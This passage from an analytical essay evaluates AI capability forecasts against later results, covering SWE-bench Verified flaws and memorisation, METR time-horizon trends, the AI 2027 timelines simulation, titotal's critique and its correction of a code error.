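The last column lists the best published results, so it mainly tests the high-elicitation forecasts. These were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Their root-mean-square error was 0.12, somewhat worse than the 0.095 in the backtest, though two results are too few to establish much. Both forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change, which would have been off by about 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and 37 on Cybench.

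The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was far too low, but the forecast and the score of 1.13 aren't directly comparable. The forecast was based on agents on which the testers had spent little effort, while the survey question allowed many attempts at each task. The 1.13 also covers only five of the seven problems.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of the models they used to fit them came before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Later scores fit this warning on Cybench and RE-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified.

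They also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. They expected an expert-level score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached that score about a year early, which was still inside the interval, but the interval spanned nearly eight years, so this was a weak test. For 90% on Cybench, their best guess was also December 2026, and the interval began in April 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, in every attempt.

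The survey respondents did about as well as the curve on the first two benchmarks and missed in the same directions. On Cybench, some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. The organisers had also told them that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned from the score of about 72% that OpenAI announced for o3 during the survey. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score because it allowed five attempts at each problem, so these respondents may have started too high. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overshoot, with a forecast of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

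Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within about 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of those for Cybench. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 146 ranges for SWE-bench Verified concern a single outcome.

### How SWE-bench Verified stopped being a good test

Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the overshoot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the problem did not ask for. If no model could solve these 82 problems, the highest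 possible score would be about 84%, and Pimpale and colleagues' curve, which has a ceiling of 100%, would have levelled off too late.

Epoch AI doubted this explanation. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page puts the error rate at only 5–10%, and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, well above the supposed maximum.

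A model can pass a flawed test if it has memorised the answer. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them. Anthropic also found signs of memorisation, but argues that it doesn't explain the improvement. The new model led its predecessor by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. When Anthropic removed the most suspicious-looking 8–15% of problems from each of three versions of the benchmark, including that one, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

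This makes the forward test hard to score. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic's result came a month later. That was a very good forecast of the published score, but it is weaker evidence that their curve tracks programming ability, because some unknown part of the last rise may be recall. The score also depends on the test set-up. When Epoch AI upgraded its set-up in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher.

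OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later reported that the best pass rate on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which leaves little room for a long-range forecast there either.

### One scale for many benchmarks

When benchmarks wear out this fast, each provides only a short record to extrapolate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale:

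score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, they would score about 23% and 88%. Researchers can therefore compare two models that nobody has run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

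This gives 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or 255 numbers. The data can't determine all of them, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which left 253 adjustable parameters for 1,324 scores. The missing information is harmless here because it affects only the units of the scale.

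In cross-validation, the S-curve did about as well as a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, with a typical error of about 0.10 for both. This test therefore doesn't show which structure is right, although the two differ in how a model approaches a perfect score. With some models held out at random, capability on the scale also predicted time horizons well (R² = 0.85), whereas SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted them worse than a constant guess would have. The scale also predicts SWE-bench Verified scores poorly, with a prediction that is too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies may be training for different skills, which a single capability number can't represent.

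The test closest to real forecasting split the data by date. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in frontier capability from September 2024 and slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because it was just before reasoning models arrived. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the forecast was even lower. The capability scores seem to have been calculated from the full data set, so later results may have influenced the scores from before the cutoff.

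Anthropic dealt with that problem in its own version of the scale by refitting everything at each past release date, using only the data available then. Its researchers could then check whether each new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. They found that capability had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where they placed the break. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is very uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model's capability. A similar method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of Ho and colleagues' artificial data sets, none of which contained one.

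Ho and colleagues' forecast assumes a steady gain of 0.55 units a year and reaches about 4.4 units by October 2028. If the faster pace is real and lasts, the forecast will be too low, but Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the change will continue.

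## The growing length of tasks that AI can complete

A gain of 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale has no everyday meaning. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures capability in human working time. In March 2025, it published a trend in AI time horizons with only two fitted parameters, and forecasters have relied on it heavily since. By November 2026, twenty months of later results were available to test the trend.

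### From timed human work to a trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. A computer scores all of them.

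Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve to its results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

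Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points determine the curve, which gives the model a 19% chance of completing a four-hour task.

The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons of 13 models from 2019 to early 2025:

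log₂ h = a + (release date) / d

The two fitted parameters are a, which sets the starting level, and d, the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the S-curves don't force this growth to be exponential. But METR used the data to choose the shape of the trend, and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. A fair test of the shape therefore needs other data.

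Kwa and colleagues had already run one such test, using older models. They first estimated a doubling time for task length of 191 days, with very wide error bars, from only ten models, none older than GPT-4. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, without looking at how AI models did on them, so that they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time over all six years was within about 11% of the earlier estimate. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the longer trend also includes the newer models.

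Because the trend line has so few parameters, it is a natural baseline for more complex simulations, such as the AI 2027 timelines model and models in which AI speeds up AI research.

### What the trend predicted for November 2026

If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about 7 hours after 20 months if it doubled every seven months. But in the March paper, Kwa and colleagues also estimated a much faster doubling time of 104 days, a little over three months, using only models from 2024. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the 2024 pace as possibly a doubling every four months.

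| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 7 hours |
| 2023 to early 2025, without the shortest tasks | 191 days | 9 hours |
| 2024, METR's July 2025 figure | 4 months | 32 hours |
| 2024, Kwa and colleagues' figure | 104 days | 58 hours |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

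The four-month forecast was by far the most accurate, at about a fifth too high. The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the 104-day forecast was too high by a factor of two. All three were more accurate than assuming no change, which would have been wrong by a factor of 27.

Statistical error in the original fit doesn't explain why the seven-month trend missed. Even a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of the fit's interval, predicts a time horizon of only 12 hours. Also starting from 94 minutes, the top of METR's error range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raises the prediction to 18 or 19 hours. The interval came from resampling tasks and test runs while assuming a constant rate of progress, but the rate apparently wasn't constant.

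The two November figures also don't quite match. Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months means an average doubling time of 4.2 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have led to 47 hours. Growth may have sped up, or the true starting point may have been about 35 minutes, which is within the error range.

### The fitting window as a third parameter

Anyone who extends METR's trend line has to choose which years to fit it to, and no theory determines that choice. The fitting window is in effect another adjustable parameter, and changing it here moved the forecast from 7 hours to 58 hours.

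Kwa and colleagues went back to 2019 because, they wrote, the short windows had too few models for a robust extrapolation. This was a reasonable way to handle a version of the trade-off that Shmueli describes between bias and estimation variance. A short window gives a noisy slope. Lengthening it makes the slope more stable, but the slope will be wrong if the pace has changed.

Estimates of the doubling time for a single year are noisy. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues gave 104 days, while *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave about 185 days in August 2025. It also gave 135 days for 2025 up to then. A single year has so few models that adding or dropping one at either end can change the slope a lot.

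Once the results are in, it is easy to remember only the period whose trend matched them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, although the headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. I would count the forward test as a failure for the long-run rate, a success for METR's tentative remark about 2024, and fairly good evidence that growth stayed roughly exponential.

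*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends two trend lines for task length, one fitted from 2019 and one from 2023, to show the choice of starting year. It also includes a backtest that fits a line only to models from before coding agents took off and compares it with later models. According to the paper, this backtest cannot validate the future path.

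Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a second public forecast from the trend. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster, so Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. November's 27 hours looks far closer to the January forecast, but it was measured on a different set of tasks, so it can't show which guess was better.

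### Whether the later figures measure the same thing

METR had already changed its tasks once before November. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks.

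A revision of this size can change whether a forecast looks right. Suppose someone had extrapolated from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, using the 135-day doubling time estimated that month. METR's original figure of 138 minutes would have given a forecast of about 26 hours for November 2026, almost exactly the reported result. The revised figure of 214 minutes would have given about 40 hours.

The old suite also had too few hard tasks left. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 6 hours and 60 hours would both have passed. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. The harder tasks in the November report were meant to extend the range, but they also broke the continuity of the forward test.

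New tasks can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Nine months after the March paper, one of its main authors wrote in a list of limitations that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If such tasks are harder for AI than older tasks that take humans the same time, they lower the measured horizon, and a correct forecast of 100 hours would seem to fail.

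Errors in estimated task lengths can also make a bad forecast look good. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised suite, and used estimates for the rest. If the estimates for tasks of around 27 hours were double the true lengths, while those for one-hour tasks were right, the real horizon in November would be 13.5 hours. The average doubling time would then be 5.3 months, roughly midway between the four-month and seven-month forecasts.

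An error that affects all tasks equally does much less harm, because doubling every task length doubles every horizon without changing the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and lead METR to underestimate growth. This possible bias could not be tested without more data from METR.

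The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so if models improved steadily, their time horizons would grow quickly through that range. This may explain some of the fast growth in 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of under 10 minutes. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, which lies above 30 minutes, where the relation is close to linear.

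Even a perfect match would cover only the kind of work in the suite. In the METR author's list, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam obtained the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so the gap partly reflects that conversion. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on other tasks. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did, which would mean that the trend doesn't apply to that work either.

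For very long tasks, it isn't clear what a correct measurement would be. Cotra points out that people can usually split a year-long software project into shorter pieces, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred tiny tasks. An AI system that could reliably do two-week tasks might then make progress on projects of any length, and there would be no clear way to test a forecast of a one-year horizon.

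### What a confirmed trend explains

METR's trend line predicts task length from release date alone, and dates don't cause progress. Growth in computing power, research staff or spending could each produce the same line. If a government capped the computing power used for training, the line's forecast would not change.

The faster pace since 2024 has at least two candidate causes. One is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. It suits programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in these fields. The other is AI's own contribution to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the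 acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

These causes could affect future growth differently. Gains from reinforcement learning might slow once developers can't devote a much larger share of their computing power to it, while AI's help with research might keep growing. If the 3.6-month doubling time lasts, the horizon will grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month, by about September 2027. At the old seven-month doubling time, it will reach that length in mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than Kwa and colleagues' original range of late 2028 to early 2031. The trend line alone isn't evidence for one pace over the other.

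## The AI 2027 timelines model: several curves through the same data

METR's trend line can't show whether the faster pace since 2024 will last, fade or increase further. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave each possibility a probability and used these probabilities in a simulation. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which a leading company automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

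The simulation estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every research engineer on staff. The simulation is run thousands of times. Each run draws the uncertain parameters from ranges the forecasters chose, and together the runs give a spread of dates.

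### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon and keeps doubling it until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. It then adds some months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal models have over public ones. The table lists Lifland's parameters, with time horizons in working time (a year is 2,000 hours).

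| Parameter | Median (80% range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% time horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, weighing fitted trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Later doubling times | 45% chance that they shrink, 45% constant, 10% that they lengthen | Judgement |
| Size of the change | 10% per doubling (no range) | Judgement |
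| Time horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Extra time for speed and cost | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, informed by price trends |
| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research by AI | 1.1 times at the start, 8.5 times at the end | Judgement |

The simulation measures the progress still needed in months at the 2024 rate. To model the speed-up, it increases the progress made in each calendar month as AI gets better at helping with research.

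In Dave and colleagues' terms, the first doubling time is anchored and most of the other numbers are stipulated. Lifland and Jurkovic never calibrated the simulation as a whole to past data. With these numbers, the simulation gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method. It begins by estimating when AI systems will "saturate" RE-Bench, meaning they average 1.5 on five of its seven problems, roughly what the best human could do. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2 to past high scores, and the curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. For the simulation, each forecaster entered a range of dates informed by this result instead of the result itself. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

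The forecasters then listed what a system that had saturated RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave estimates for the same list.

| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
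| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's own account of the forecast, endorses the method as "clever". The medians differ because the forecasters made different judgements, which nobody could check because benchmarks for most of these gaps did not exist.

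The list of gaps may also be incomplete. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, forecasts of this kind have a poor record because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The "anything else" row is meant to cover missing gaps, but the forecasters were guessing at the size of gaps they had not thought of.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The most disputed assumption is that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter by a fraction α, then

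time for n doublings = T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches T/α. With α at 10%, all future doublings take a total of 45 months, ten times as long as the first. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. The limit is 90 months (October 2032) if α is 5%, and 30 months (October 2027) if α is 15%.

Solving for the time horizon after t months gives

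h = h₀ / (1 − αt/T)ᵏ, with k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

Each curve in the next table starts at 15 minutes, and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. The curves don't account for AI speeding up research.

| Months from start | Constant doubling time | 5% shorter each time | 10% shorter | 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 minutes | 38 minutes | 38 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
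| 24 | 10 hours | 17 hours | 38 hours | 239 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 249 hours | 9,900 hours | infinite |

After six months the curves are indistinguishable. After a year the highest is about 40% above the lowest. That gap is still smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the error range extended to 59% above the estimate. By the third year, the 10% curve has reached five working years, while the constant curve is at 64 hours.

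Past data separate the curves only slightly better. Extended two years into the past, the curves give time horizons between 22 and 73 seconds, which differ by a factor of about 3.3. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 changed by a factor of 2.4 when it revised its tasks. A modeller who also adjusts the first doubling time can bring the curves closer together, so a couple of years of noisy measurements are barely enough to distinguish 5% from 15%.

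When each doubling takes less time than the last, other disagreements also matter less. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years on METR's kind of task, which is much tidier than real work. Jurkovic's figure was 1.5 months, about 80 times shorter. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the two thresholds are reached 28 months apart (after 73 and 45 months). If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, they are reached only 8 months apart (after 37 and 29 months). For Lifland's threshold, the choice of curve therefore changes the forecast by 36 months, more than the disagreement about the threshold does under either curve.

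### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, focusing mostly on the first method. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, quotes the main objections and answers them. The most general objection was that people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks both a strong conceptual justification and validation against existing data.

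titotal pointed out that the limit T/α does not contain the starting time horizon. If AI systems in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months. It has to fit more doublings into the same period, but almost all of the extra ones take next to no time.

titotal also ran the simulation backwards, which Lifland and Jurkovic had not done before publishing. With Jurkovic's parameters, the speed-up from AI fell to about 0.6 in 2022. Taken literally, AI tools were then making research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. The time horizons looked wrong too, and the curve with shrinking doublings fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

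In the critique, titotal then fitted two three-parameter curves to 11 of METR's data points. One was the shrinking-doubling curve, which fitted best with a first doubling of 4.6 months and 8.4% shrinkage. In the other, the logarithm of the time horizon follows a quadratic, so the horizon grows ever faster but stays finite. The two curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

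titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a story about why some data points deserve more weight than others. METR's long-run trend reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. The faster trend of 2024–2025 reaches them in 2027 and 2029. A curve that levels off at 10 hours never reaches either. titotal endorsed none of the six. The objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had picked a narrow part of this range and added at least nine parameters, when so few data points could hardly support three.

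### The authors' reply

The backward run exposed a programming error. Lifland intended the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the end. Halfway through, the extra speed should be √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, for a total speed-up of 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. This made simulated future progress too fast and let the multiplier drop below 1 in the past. Correcting the error delayed the median date by nine months.

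This and other corrections, many of them from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest single change was to the model's structure, where a more careful treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It described the change as substantial but normal for a young field, and pointed out that 30% is still a serious possibility.

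With the error fixed, the curve with shrinking doublings matched METR's past measurements much better, while the curve with constant doublings matched the earliest ones worse. The closer match is weak evidence for shrinking doublings, even though nobody had tuned the curve to those points, because a single jump in 2024 from one constant rate to another would also explain it. The AI Futures Project attributed the match largely to luck. The 10% curve also fits because its seven doublings leading up to 15 minutes take 49 months, an average of 7 months each, which is the long-run rate METR had already published. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the change from that rate to a faster one as a reason for considering shrinking doublings.

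The reply to the 15-nanosecond problem was that anyone who changes the starting time horizon should also change the starting doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a less capable system should start with a longer doubling time. For example, a system with a time horizon of 15 seconds is about six doublings behind one at 15 minutes, so its next doubling should take 8.4 months instead of 4.5. The limit then moves from 45 months to 84. This answers the objection if the ease of doubling depends on the time horizon.

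The AI Futures Project gave two reasons to think that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. An AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Long tasks also depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so improving those skills should help with tasks of many lengths. The project therefore came to think that the original 45% probability of shrinking doubling times had been too low.

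These arguments support faster growth eventually, but they don't establish the value of α or when the shrinking starts. Lifland tried to estimate α from experience of coding projects, without first working out what the answers would imply. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied about 7% shrinkage per doubling, while comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years implied about 30%. If these estimates are right, the percentage isn't constant, and the early data available to researchers would understate the later acceleration.

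The remaining disagreement is about what to do when data are scarce. In a first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that more validation would be good, but said they could not feasibly validate every component of a model that included all the factors they considered highly relevant. If they left a factor out, they argued, they would just have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards. They considered theirs the least bad model available. People have to make decisions that depend on when AI arrives anyway. For example, someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is implicitly betting that it will arrive late. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

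Because the assumptions were written down, strangers found a nine-month error that nobody could have found in an unexplained guess. It is harder to show that writing them down made the dates more accurate. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either method's output, because of factors the model left out. Lifland judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that 2030 looked more accurate than the second method's December 2028. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected an even more capable system, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. If that happens, the original simulation's dates would look more accurate than the adjusted date.

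### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its authors could compare them with events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

That figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the authors considered less central, so they averaged within categories first and then across them. The categories varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

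AI's effect on the speed of software research got an especially low grade. The AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high, which arguably made the grading unfairly harsh. One of the authors made the same point in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Suppose a scenario has a quantity growing from 10 to 20 in a year, while in reality it grows from 6 to 12. It doubles in both cases, but the scenario reached 12 after about three months, so real progress is graded at roughly 26% of the scenario's pace.

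Time horizons are the part of the grading most directly relevant to the simulation. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of one curve and 0.66 times the pace of another. The first curve was a typical run of the simulation, chosen from those that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. The second was the curve shown to the public, which did not come from the simulation. It was meant to be a simple curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the last, but an error applied that reduction to doublings of the *logarithm* of the time horizon instead, which made growth in 2025 much faster.

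Before anyone found the error, Kokotajlo and Alexander presented new METR results as modest support for the scenario because the results fell near the public curve. The AI Futures Project later argued that the results would have looked even more favourable against the correct curve, which was lower. It also acknowledged that the results were mostly evidence about the current doubling time, not about whether that time was shrinking.

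Even the estimate of the current doubling time depended on the start date. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. Counting from February, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released with a horizon of 15 minutes, the doubling time is about 7 months. Counting from April, when the simulation starts, it is about 5 months. (The AI Futures Project gives 4, apparently because it counted the interval as 3.2 months instead of 4.2.) By the end of 2025, the project had lengthened its estimate to 5.5 months or more. After new METR data, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened it to 4 or 4.5 months.

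In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70–90%, and used 75% for its projections. Part of the rise from 65% may come from changes to the list of predictions. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

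### What one path can test

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace doesn't mean the simulation failed, because the scenario was only one of many possible futures and the simulation gave a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project calculated that, at this pace, coding automation would arrive in late 2027, or in mid-2028 allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both dates fall between the two methods' original medians, August 2027 and December 2028. Many of the graded predictions, including revenue and valuation, also have no counterpart in the simulation.

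The grade of 1.04 for time horizons is more relevant, but it covers less than a year, which is too short to separate curves with very different futures. A harder test was due at the end of 2026, when the same typical run of the simulation had an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's November figure for public models was 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% figure is about a quarter of that, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is around 7 hours. The actual time horizon would then be about four doublings behind the simulated one, or more than a year at METR's latest doubling time. Some of the shortfall may come from METR's new, harder tasks. The shortfall is evidence against this fast run, but much weaker evidence against the simulation as a whole, which included many slower runs.

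The 27-hour result still does not determine the shape of the curve. The next table shows three curves that start at one hour in March 2025, again without a separate speed-up from AI.

| First doubling | Shrinkage | November 2026 | Doubling time by then | November 2028 | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months | none | 27 hours | 4.2 months | 1,400 hours | never |
| 4.5 months | 5% | 30 hours | 3.5 months | 8,700 hours | September 2032 |
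| 5 months | 10% | 29 hours | 3.0 months | 1.1 million hours | May 2029 |

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is closest to the 5% curve. However, we can't tell from time horizons alone whether doublings are getting inherently easier or AI is speeding up research. If METR is right about AI's part in the acceleration at Anthropic, a curve with no shrinkage plus some help from AI could fit just as well.

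## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Four models calculate how much AI contributes to its own progress. In each, better AI leads to faster AI research, which leads to better AI. This loop is hard to test against past data because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### The feedback loop

All four models measure capability by "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If new algorithms reach the same performance with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. That increases the amount of research, which makes software more efficient and so raises effective compute again.

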